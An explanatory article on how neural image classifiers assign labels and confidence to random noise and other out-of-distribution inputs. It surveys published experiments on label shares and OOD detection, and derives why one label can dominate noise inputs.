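# How neural classifiers respond to random and out-of-distribution inputs

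## What a classifier does with an input unlike its training data

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts its numerical weights using labelled examples so that it can label new ones. For instance, a digit classifier learns from scans of handwritten digits to return one of ten labels. But it accepts any array of numbers of the right size, so it will also return a digit for a photograph of a dog, a letter of the alphabet, or randomly generated grey static. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data.

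Work on this subject often uses three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale scans of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From input to label

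Formally, a classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. That probability is the model's confidence.

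Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier labels the image "cat" with confidence 0.66. If the cat logit rises by 2 and the others stay the same, the confidence rises to 0.93. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many of the high probabilities that networks give to inputs they have no basis for judging to this fast growth of the exponential. Small changes in the logits shift the probabilities substantially, and an even spread over the classes is rare.

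A classifier passes its input through a stack of layers to produce the logits. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes $\max(0, t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling shrinks the array by replacing each small patch with its largest or average value. A normalisation layer shifts and rescales its inputs to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset.

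### Why there is no "none of these"

A classifier gives each input the label with the largest of its $K$ logits, so every input gets a label. The inputs that share a label form its class region, and the $K$ class regions together fill the input space, with ties only at their borders. This design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which would make a "none of these" answer useless. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

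The softmax also discards the information that such an answer would need, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −8, −9 and −9.9, but the probabilities are still 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, interprets $e^{z_k}$ as an unnormalised likelihood that class $k$ produced the input. Dividing it by the sum over all $K$ classes gives the probability that class $k$ produced the input, assuming that one of the $K$ classes did. Under this interpretation, the sum measures how well the classes fit the input at all, but the softmax output does not retain it.

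The "energy" score, one of the standard OOD scores that *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) lists, uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is 2.42 for the original logits and −7.58 for the lowered ones. But cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not change when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, so training does not directly teach the network to make the sum large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. Whether the sum differs in this way has to be tested empirically.

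One way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to add a class called "other", but Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, objected that nobody can train on examples of everything unknown. An experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, supports this objection. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Other designs change the output layer. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on plant diseases, includes a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all the outputs can be "no" at once.

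### Label, confidence and detectability

Three questions about an out-of-distribution input are easy to confuse: which label the classifier gives it, how confident the classifier is, and whether a score computed from the model can identify the input as out-of-distribution. The answer to one does not necessarily determine the others.

Label share is the fraction of inputs from a stated distribution that a classifier gives a particular label. Label shares on noise can be extremely lopsided. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports an ImageNet network that labelled 93.6% of its noise images "prayer rug". A lopsided share need not come with high confidence. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), the ImageNet network Inception-v4 gave "Kite", its leading class on 100 noise images, an average probability of 0.084. That is far more than the 0.001 each class would get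 from an even spread over 1,000 classes, but still far too low to ordinarily count as confident.

An input unlike the training data can receive high confidence and still be easy to flag. Researchers usually measure flagging with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed uniform noise to a small MNIST network and found a mean confidence of 83%. Confidence alone still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 99%, because the digits nearly always received even higher confidence. Gaussian noise, whose pixel values follow a bell curve, received a mean confidence of 91% from the same network, and the AUROC fell to 90%.

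Their other networks show that detecting foreign inputs by confidence also depends on how confident the network is on familiar images. A CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network both had a mean confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC for separating the noise from familiar images was 97% for the first and 88% for the second. A likely reason is that a classifier with 100 classes is less confident on its own images, so noise at 77% stands out less.

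These were small networks from 2016, but the gap between the questions remains, and Li and colleagues argue that it cannot close for a model trained only on familiar classes. A classifier of cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the model may label it confidently, and no score computed from its outputs will reveal the mistake. The model can also be unsure about a familiar input, such as a photograph that shows two ImageNet objects. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, for every score based on logits.

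Flawed tests may explain part of such failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the conceptual point but describes a benchmark whose "foreign" set contained a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. This correction concerns only one benchmark and does not refute the cat-and-dog argument.

### Kinds of foreign input

"Unlike the training data" covers inputs that have little in common with one another.

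In a uniform random input, each pixel takes an independent value, evenly distributed across the allowed range of 0 to 1. These are the easiest out-of-distribution inputs to make and to reason about. Other kinds of noise, such as Gaussian or blurred noise, can give quite different results, so a finding about "noise" means little unless we know which kind was used.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) multiplied uniform noise by a constant. The confidence of ordinary ReLU networks climbed towards 1 as the constant grew. This scaling mostly produces arrays that are not valid images, because their values fall outside the allowed pixel range. Image software normally prevents such inputs, but they can occur when a program fails to convert pixel values from the 0–255 scale to the 0–1 scale. Very large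 inputs can also occur in domains such as sensor readings, where values have no natural upper limit.

Natural images of unknown classes have no correct label among those the classifier can choose. Researchers call this semantic shift, and they call the inputs near or far OOD depending on how much the new class resembles the old ones. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label if the classifier was trained on cats, and this kind of change is usually called covariate shift. Classifiers can be very confident about near-OOD inputs. *Global Multiclass Classification and Dataset Construction via Heterogeneous Local Experts* (2020) reports that MNIST classifiers that had never seen a particular digit were often extremely confident about images of it.

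The remaining inputs come from a search. It starts from an image, possibly pure noise, then repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the probability of some class and adjusts the pixels to shift that probability. The result is called a fooling image if it looks like nothing to a human, and an adversarial example if it is a real image with barely visible changes that flip the label. Because the search uses knowledge of the model, both kinds of image show how the model can be made to respond, which may be very different from how it responds to a randomly drawn input.

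Hein and colleagues tested the same networks on most of these kinds of input. The table gives their results for networks trained in the ordinary way, with AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Input | MNIST network: mean confidence | AUROC | CIFAR-10 network: mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test images | 0.991 | – | 0.949 | – |
| Blurred noise | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
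| Unknown classes (handwritten letters; CIFAR-100) | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| Noise altered by search | 1.000 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| Test images altered by search | 0.999 | 0.358 | 1.000 | 0.034 |

Half of the blurred noise images began as uniform noise and half as training images with their pixels shuffled. All were then smoothed and stretched back to full contrast. The MNIST network was less confident on blurred noise than on unknown classes, while the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on it, so neither type of input consistently draws more confidence. The noise images altered by the search drew the highest confidence in every case. The search could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and the altered images still looked nothing like digits or photographs. An AUROC of 0.031 means that the altered noise received higher confidence than a real digit in about 97% of pairs.

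### The geometry of uniform noise

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a 784-dimensional box. A uniform random input is a point picked evenly from this box. Most of the images in the box look much alike.

A pixel drawn uniformly from [0, 1] has mean 0.5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1/12} \approx 0.289$. Averaging 784 independent pixels divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{784} = 28$, so the mean brightness of a noise image is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.010. The square of a pixel's value has mean 1/3 and variance $1/5 - 1/9 = 4/45$, so the squared length of the image as a vector has mean $784/3 \approx 261.3$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{784 \times 4/45} \approx 8.35$. The length is therefore about 16.2, with a standard deviation of about $8.35/(2 \times 16.2) \approx 0.26$. The textbook chapter *Some observations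 about high-dimensional data* makes the general point that the argument for relying on the average of a large sample also applies to a single point with very many coordinates.

MNIST digits are much darker than typical noise images because most of each scan is black background. The training set has a mean pixel value of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, as a short script in the forum thread *MNIST mean and std* confirms. The average digit's mean brightness is therefore some 36 standard deviations below that of noise images. Its length is also shorter, about $28 \times \sqrt{0.1307^2 + 0.3081^2} \approx 9.4$ (strictly, the root-mean-square length over the set). Individual digits vary in brightness, but a cutoff of 0.3 includes any digit less than twice as bright as the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded numbers, all images with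 a mean brightness below 0.3 together fill less than one part in $10^{27}$ of the box.

Smoothness distinguishes photographs from noise. Average brightness would not, because it is often close to 0.5 in photographs too. Two neighbouring pixels of a noise image differ by 1/3 on average, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph of sky, skin or a wall hardly differ. Most photographs should easily meet the condition that at least half of their horizontally adjacent pixel pairs differ by no more than 0.1. A similar bound shows that the 28 by 28 images meeting this condition fill less than one part in $10^{73}$ of the box. Real images of either kind therefore occupy a negligible part of the space on which the classifier is defined.

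Noise images are alike only in such summary measures. Any two of them are about 11.4 apart, which is large relative to their length of 16.2, and no particular pixel has the same value across them.

The share of uniform noise that a classifier assigns to a class is the fraction of the input box that the class region fills. Test accuracy barely constrains that fraction, because the test images come from a part of the box too small to affect it. Two networks with the same accuracy on digits could in principle divide the noise among the ten labels in entirely different ways. The similarity of noise images to one another also doesn't by itself determine whether they get the same label. A rule that checks only whether the top left pixel is brighter than 0.5 would split uniform noise evenly between two labels, while a rule that checks whether mean brightness is above 0.3 would assign practically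 all of it to one.

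## Which labels random inputs receive

In 2019, two groups published counts of the labels that trained classifiers gave to large batches of random images. None of the classifiers came close to using every label equally often, and the most frequent label depended on both the network and the dataset. Most of the counts come from small networks that were simple even for 2019, so current vision models may behave differently.

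### Noise sent to digit classifiers

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to a test accuracy of 99.2%, then fed it white noise, meaning images whose pixels are independent of one another. They do not say which distribution each pixel value follows. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression (test accuracy 92.46%), in which each logit is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant. The table shows how many noise images received each label.

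| Label | Convolutional network | Share | Logistic regression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,872 | 0.04% | 1,224,753 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 326 | 0.003% | 1,667 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 605,723 | 6.1% | 2,285,769 | 22.9% |
| 3 | 213,157 | 2.1% | 474,457 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 7,817 | 0.08% | 456 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 5,779 | 0.06% | 275,214 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 2,856 | 0.03% | 5,601,765 | 56.0% |
| 7 | 1,700 | 0.02% | 130,748 | 1.3% |
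| 8 | 9,151,544 | 91.5% | 5,139 | 0.05% |
| 9 | 7,226 | 0.07% | 32 | 0.0003% |

The paper's text mentions one million noise images, but the counts in its figure add up to exactly ten million for each classifier.

The convolutional network labelled 91.5% of the noise images as 8, while seven of the ten digits together received 0.3%. Borji and Lin suggest that 8 may be the most common label because it shares a lot of structure with other digits. The logistic regression results make it doubtful that the digit's shape alone explains this. That classifier learned from the same scans, but it labelled more than half of the noise images as 6 and only about one in 2,000 as 8. However, a linear model may respond to different aspects of a shape than a convolutional network does.

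The same paper reports results for two more MNIST classifiers, a network with one fully connected hidden layer and a recurrent network, which reads the image piece by piece. One of them gave the label 8 to 86.2% of ten million noise images and 0 to 10.6%. The other gave the label 3 to 73.0% of a hundred million noise images, 2 to 14.6% and 5 to 11.7%. Neither labelled any image 1 or 4.

Digit frequencies in the training data do not explain these shares. MNIST has roughly the same number of images of each digit, and all four classifiers almost never labeled noise as 1, the most common digit.

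With ten million images, sampling error is negligible (the standard error of the 91.5% figure is about 0.01 percentage points). A larger source of uncertainty is that each column describes only one trained network. If Borji and Lin had trained the same network again from different starting weights, it might have favoured another digit.

### Differences between datasets

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, used black-and-white (Bernoulli) noise, in which each pixel was independently white with probability $p$ and black otherwise. They drew 60,000 images at each of ten values of $p$, from 0.01 (almost entirely black) to 0.91 (almost entirely white). They wanted to copy a network from its outputs on this noise, so they had reason to check whether every label appeared often enough to learn from.

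The same small convolutional architecture was trained on four datasets of 28 by 28 greyscale images, each with ten classes. Among them, KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and notMNIST contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. If the noise images were split evenly among the ten labels, each label would receive 60,000.

| Dataset | Accuracy on real images | Rarest label on noise | Images with that label |
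|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 6 | 198 |
| KMNIST | 94.79% | class 8 | 272 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.16% | sneaker | 12 |
| notMNIST | 88.62% | J | 3,950 |

The network trained on Fashion-MNIST gave noise its rarest label 5,000 times less often than an even split would, while the network trained on notMNIST gave its rarest label only about 15 times less often. Roberts and colleagues also describe the notMNIST network's labels as more uniform overall. The architecture and the noise were the same each time, so the difference must come from the training data or from chance differences between training runs. The network that was least accurate on real images labeled noise most evenly, but four networks are too few to establish a relationship, and the Fashion-MNIST network does not fit the pattern.

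These counts are more informative about the rare labels than about the common ones. Each value of $p$ contributed 60,000 images, so even if all 198 images labelled 6 came from a single value, they would make up only 0.33% of the images at that value. But a network could give one label to nearly all the dark images and another to nearly all the bright ones. Its labels would then look fairly varied over the whole batch but be almost constant at any single value of $p$.

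In both MNIST experiments, the convolutional network classified 0.03% of the noise inputs as 6. Borji and Lin's network classified 0.003% as 1, but Roberts and colleagues' network must have classified at least 0.03% as 1, because none of its labels was rarer than 6. Roberts and colleagues used a different noise distribution and a slightly different architecture, and either could explain the difference.

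Borji and Lin made the noise more like real images by building it from Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. They worked out which mixtures of wavelets reproduce the training images, then drew random mixtures within the same range. The resulting images look like smooth, blotchy patterns instead of static. A Fashion-MNIST network labelled a million of them, calling 48.4% bag, 21.6% pullover and 18.4% shirt. The other labels had smaller shares, down to 203 images for sneaker and 3 for sandal, whereas an even split would have given each label 100,000. Sneaker was also very rare with the black-and-white noise.

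### Noise sent to ImageNet networks

Borji and Lin also gave a million random images to each of seven networks trained on ImageNet and counted how many of the 1,000 classes received no images.

| Network | Classes with no images | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 539 | 461 |
| ResNet152 | 564 | 436 |
| MNASNet | 922 | 78 |
| VGG-19 | 994 | 6 |
| DenseNet201 | 998 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | 999 | 1 |
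| GoogLeNet | 999 | 1 |

SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each gave a single label to all one million images. The two ResNets used more than 400 labels, but this count doesn't show how evenly the images were spread among them. For example, a ResNet could have given one label to 90% of the images and hundreds of other labels to the rest.

Borji and Lin suggest that a million images were too few to cover all the classes. More images might well produce some of the missing classes, but those classes would still be rare. If a classifier assigns a fraction $p$ of noise images to a class, the probability that the class receives none of a million independent images is about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000p}$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is 3 in a million, so a class with no images very probably has a share below that, compared with 1,000 in a million if the images were split evenly among the classes.

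The experiment's design limits what it implies about ImageNet networks in normal use. The images were Gabor mixtures modelled on CIFAR-10 photographs, not white noise, and they were 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224. Borji and Lin chose the small size to save computation and acknowledge that the full size would be better. A ResNet shrinks its input 32-fold along each side before the final pooling step, so a full-sized image reaches that step as a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors and a 32-pixel image as a single vector. Both the size and the content of the images were therefore unfamiliar to the networks, and the table cannot separate the two effects. All seven networks are also convolutional designs from before 2020.

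Some results from full-sized networks are consistent with this, such as the network that favoured "prayer rug". Similar texture could explain that label, since a prayer rug is covered in fine detail, but it doesn't readily explain Inception-v4's leading label for noise, "Kite", which in ImageNet is a bird of prey.

### Partly blanked images

A partly blacked-out photograph lies between a familiar image and an empty one. Such images are common in practice because many tools for explaining a classifier's decision remove part of the image and measure how the prediction changes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how the removal itself affects the labels. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and blacked out squares in random order.

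ResNet-50, a convolutional network, spread its labels almost evenly over the classes when the photographs were intact. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of the new labels had little to do with the original subject. With half of each photograph blacked out, the labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Black squares scattered over an image do look somewhat like a crossword. Jain and colleagues conclude that the network was responding to the pattern of missing squares rather than to what remained of the photograph, and they call this effect missingness bias.

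Some concentration is unavoidable as more of the image disappears, because once every square is black, all the photographs are the same image and must receive the same label. Notably, though, the labels were already this concentrated when half of each photograph was still visible.

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, so a researcher can delete a square instead of painting it black. With half the tokens deleted, ViT-S still spread its labels almost evenly over the classes, and it labelled the damaged flatworm photographs "flatworm" or "sea slug". This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. The transformer received fewer squares, but all were ordinary pieces of photographs, so its even spread of labels is weak evidence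 about how transformers label noise or other unfamiliar pixels.

When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out, its predictions changed much less when squares were blacked out. Such images were no longer out-of-distribution for the retrained network.

Missingness bias can undermine tools that explain a classifier's predictions. The popular tool LIME scores each region of an image by blanking out combinations of regions and recording the predictions. Jain and colleagues checked the scores by removing the regions that LIME ranked highest, which should change the label quickly if the ranking is right. For the original ResNet-50, removing random regions changed the label about as quickly. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, and for the retrained ResNet-50, LIME's ranking clearly beat a random one.

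### Dominant labels under universal perturbations

A few labels can also dominate when the inputs are photographs with a faint pattern added. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single pattern that changes a network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would do so and adds it to the pattern. It then trims the pattern to keep it faint, for example by changing no pixel by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With that limit, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network.

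The algorithm accepts any change of label, but the new labels were still concentrated. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the new label that most of its photographs received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label. The researchers call these labels dominant and hypothesise that they occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

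*FG-UAP* (2022) tested another method of making universal patterns on several networks, and the networks again assigned a few labels to a very large share of the altered photographs. In every network, the most frequent label was the one the network gave to the pattern alone. This suggests that the pattern, though barely visible to a person, acts as strong evidence for one class and outweighs the photograph.

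The two explanations are compatible, since a pattern could easily fall into a class with a large region. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred the size of the regions from altered photographs, which lie very close to real ones, and photographs fill a negligible part of the input box. A label could dominate near photographs and still be assigned to almost no uniform noise. Testing whether the same classes dominate in both cases would require running noise through the same network and comparing the most frequent labels with those produced by the pattern.

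## Why one label can take nearly all random inputs

Noise images differ from one another in almost every pixel, but a classifier combines so many pixels that most of the differences cancel. The result is nearly the same for every noise image, so if it favours one class, the classifier picks that class almost every time. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier such as logistic regression.

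### The gap between two logits

A linear classifier computes the logit of class $j$ as $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, a weighted sum of the $n$ pixels plus a constant called the bias. Class $j$ beats class $k$ when the gap between their logits is positive:

$$z_j - z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_{ji} - w_{ki})\,x_i + (b_j - b_k)$$

Suppose the pixels are independent, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gap is then

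$$m = \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_{ji} - w_{ki}) + (b_j - b_k)$$

The variances of independent terms add up, so the gap varies from image to image with standard deviation

$$s = \sigma \lVert w_j - w_k \rVert$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fixed part $m$ is the same for all noise images, while $s$ is the typical size of the fluctuation around it.

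By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms approximately follows a bell curve unless a few terms dominate it. Class $j$ therefore scores higher than class $k$ on a fraction of about $\Phi(m/s)$ of the noise images, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. It equals 0.5 at $t = 0$, 0.84 at 1, 0.977 at 2 and 0.9987 at 3.

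Each pixel has its own weight, so the terms in the sum have different distributions. Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem allows this, and *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible* (2017) applies it to the weighted sum inside a single neuron. *Sampling-Free Learning of Bayesian Quantized Neural Networks* (2019) derives the same expression, $\Phi(\text{mean}/\text{standard deviation})$, for a neuron that outputs only the sign of its sum, which is the same calculation as choosing between two classes.

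### A worked example

This example uses images of 784 pixels drawn uniformly from $[0, 1]$, so that $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma \approx 0.289$, and two classes with equal biases. Across the pixels, the weight differences $w_{ji} - w_{ki}$ have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from a trained classifier.

The weight differences add up to 0.784, so $m = 0.392$. The vector of differences has a length of about $28 \times 0.05 = 1.4$, so $s \approx 0.404$. The ratio $m/s$ is 0.97, and class $j$ scores higher on about 83% of the images.

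If the mean difference is 0.01 instead, $m$ rises to 3.92, $s$ barely changes, and the ratio is 9.5. The bell curve is an unreliable approximation that far from its centre, but by Hoeffding's inequality, class $k$ wins fewer than one image in three million.

A mean difference of 0.001 is tiny compared with the spread of 0.05. Chance alone would usually produce a larger one, because the mean of 784 independent weight differences with this spread is typically about 0.0018 from zero. A mean difference of 0.01 is more than five times that, so it would probably need a systematic cause.

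A classifier can be accurate on real images even if the fixed part is large. For instance, some edge pixels are black in every MNIST training image. If black has the value 0, ordinary gradient descent never changes the weights on these pixels, because the update to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. Noise gives these pixels nonzero values, so their untrained weights affect the label.

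The number of pixels matters because, if the mean and spread of the weight differences stay the same, $m$ grows in proportion to $n$ but $s$ grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With a mean difference of 0.001, class $j$ would win only 56% of inputs with 16 pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $m/s$ would be 13 and class $j$ would win practically all inputs of that size.

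The same result has a geometric interpretation. Noise images lie about 8.1 away from the uniform grey image in which every pixel is 0.5, but typically only 0.289 of that distance lies along the one direction that affects the gap. When the mean difference is 0.01, the border between the two classes is 2.7 away from the grey image, so almost no noise image crosses it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves a related result for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, where random noise that changes a label must be longer than the shortest label-changing perturbation by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

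With more than two classes, the predicted class must score higher than every other class. The share of noise inputs that the leading class loses is at most the sum of the shares it would lose to each other class separately. If $m/s$ is 3 against each of nine other classes, the leading class takes at least 98.8% of the noise inputs. With 999 other classes, a ratio of about 4.3 against each guarantees at least 99%.

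One label can take nearly all random inputs even if the classifier isn't highly confident. Dividing all the weights and biases by ten divides both $m$ and $s$ by ten, so the label shares stay the same. But in the two-class example with a mean difference of 0.01, the confidence on a typical noise image would fall from 98% to 60%.

### How the noise distribution changes the shares

The only properties of the noise that enter the formula are its mean and standard deviation, but the formula assumes that pixels are independent. The table uses the same illustrative weights for four kinds of noise. In the last row, each 4 by 4 block of pixels shares one random value, and the weight differences are also constant within each block.

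| Noise | Share of class $j$, mean weight difference 0.001 | Share of class $j$, mean weight difference 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 83% | practically 100% |
| Black or white with equal probability | 71% | practically 100% |
| Uniform from −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1, in 4 by 4 blocks | 60% | 99.1% |

Black-and-white pixels, or Bernoulli(0.5) noise, have the same mean as uniform pixels but three times the variance. This leaves $m$ unchanged and divides $m/s$ by $\sqrt{3}$, so the labels become more mixed. Noise centred on zero removes the brightness term from $m$, leaving only the difference in biases, which is zero in this example. The relevant mean is that of the first layer's input. Many image classifiers subtract the average training brightness before this layer, so noise with that average brightness is centred on zero when it reaches the layer.

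Changing the brightness can also change which label is most common. Suppose the mean weight difference is 0.001 in favor of class $j$, but class $k$ has a bias 0.3 higher. When each pixel is white with probability 0.01, the biases largely decide the label, and about 98% of the images are assigned to class $k$. When the probability is 0.91, the weights matter more, and about 85% are assigned to class $j$. The dominant label could likewise have changed across the ten brightness levels that Roberts and colleagues combined.

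Correlation between pixels can change $s$ but not $m$. Images of smooth noise differ more in overall brightness and in broad patches of light and dark. In the block example, the standard deviation of an image's mean brightness is 0.041, four times that of independent pixels. The effect on the labels depends on the weights. If neighbouring weight differences are similar, as in the table, $s$ becomes four times larger. If they are unrelated, they largely cancel within each block, and the share for a mean difference of 0.001 stays at 83%.

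Blurring alone would have the opposite effect, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes fine variation and adds no coarse variation. In a linear classifier, ordinary blurring therefore leaves $m$ unchanged and cannot increase $s$, ignoring effects at the image's edges. The labels become more varied only if the contrast is restored afterwards, as Hein and colleagues did with their blurred noise.

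In *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) added independent or perfectly correlated noise to the 3,380 units of a hidden layer, rather than to the image, in two small MNIST networks. Independent noise gives an output a variance proportional to the sum of the squared weights, while noise shared by all the units gives it a variance proportional to the square of the summed weights. In one network, the square of the sum was on average 51 times larger than the sum of the squares. In the other, which had nearly the same accuracy, it was smaller than the sum of the squares for the digits 0, 1 and 4. Correlation can therefore greatly increase the output's fluctuations or reduce them, depending on the trained weights.

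Roberts and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the noise distribution matters in a trained network. They trained copies of their MNIST network on its responses to different kinds of noise. The copy trained with uniform noise did barely better than guessing, the one trained with Bernoulli(0.5) noise did much better, and the one trained with spatially correlated noise did best. We would expect this order if uniform noise produced the least varied responses, but they compared the copies' accuracy, not the share of inputs given each label.

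### Convolution and average pooling

A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so each filter has the same average response to independent noise everywhere except near the image's edges. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions and passes these averages to the final layer. If there are $P$ positions and the responses are roughly independent across them, averaging leaves the mean response unchanged and shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of $\sqrt{P}$.

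*Wise-SrNet* (2021) gives grids of 7 by 7 and 16 by 16 as examples, so the average covers 49 or 256 values. If the positions were independent, averaging would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of 7 or 16. With $m/s = 0.5$ at a single position, class $j$ would receive 69% of the inputs based on that position alone. Averaging over 49 such positions would raise the ratio to 3.5 and the share to 99.98%.

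ReLUs strengthen the effect by adding a fixed part to the response even when the noise is centred on zero. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58, because negative values become zero. Each filter then has a positive average response to noise, which the final layer multiplies by its weights. Subtracting the average brightness from the image does not remove this contribution.

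After pooling, the network represents a noise image by how strongly it activates each filter on average, with little information about where. This is similar to a description of the image's texture. Two images of static have nearly the same texture even though their pixels are unrelated, so the classifier can easily give them the same label.

### Where the argument weakens

Averaging over $P$ positions reduces fluctuations by a factor of $\sqrt{P}$ only if the positions are independent, but neighbouring positions in a deep network depend on overlapping parts of the image. If every pair of 49 positions has a correlation of 0.1, averaging them shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of 2.9 instead of 7, about as much as averaging eight independent positions. Kolesnikov and Semenova found that pooling itself did little to reduce noise shared by all the units, but training a network with pooling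 changed its weights, which could reduce the noise indirectly.

Max pooling suppresses fluctuations less than averaging does. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) proved that averaging $k$ values with independent Gaussian noise divides the noise variance by $k$ and causes no systematic shift. Taking the maximum shifts the result upwards. For four values of pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the average has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, while the maximum has mean 1.03 and standard deviation 0.70. The upward shift is the same for every noise image, so it contributes to the fixed part, and one label can still dominate despite the larger fluctuations.

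Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with each kind of pooling near its input and tested it on photographs with added Gaussian noise. On aircraft, accuracy was 43.1% with average pooling and 27.3% with max pooling. On birds, it was 26.8% and 26.1%. These results support the claim that averaging suppresses noise in trained networks, but the benefit varied, and the inputs were noisy photographs rather than pure noise.

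In a deep network, the pixel formula does not give the label share, because each nonlinear layer changes the distribution of its inputs. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible* points out that a neuron's output does not follow a bell curve even when its weighted sum does. The final layer is still linear, so researchers can compute $m$ and $s$ from the last hidden layer's average responses to noise and the correlations between its units. But if a few units dominate or the units are strongly correlated, $\Phi(m/s)$ may approximate the label share poorly.

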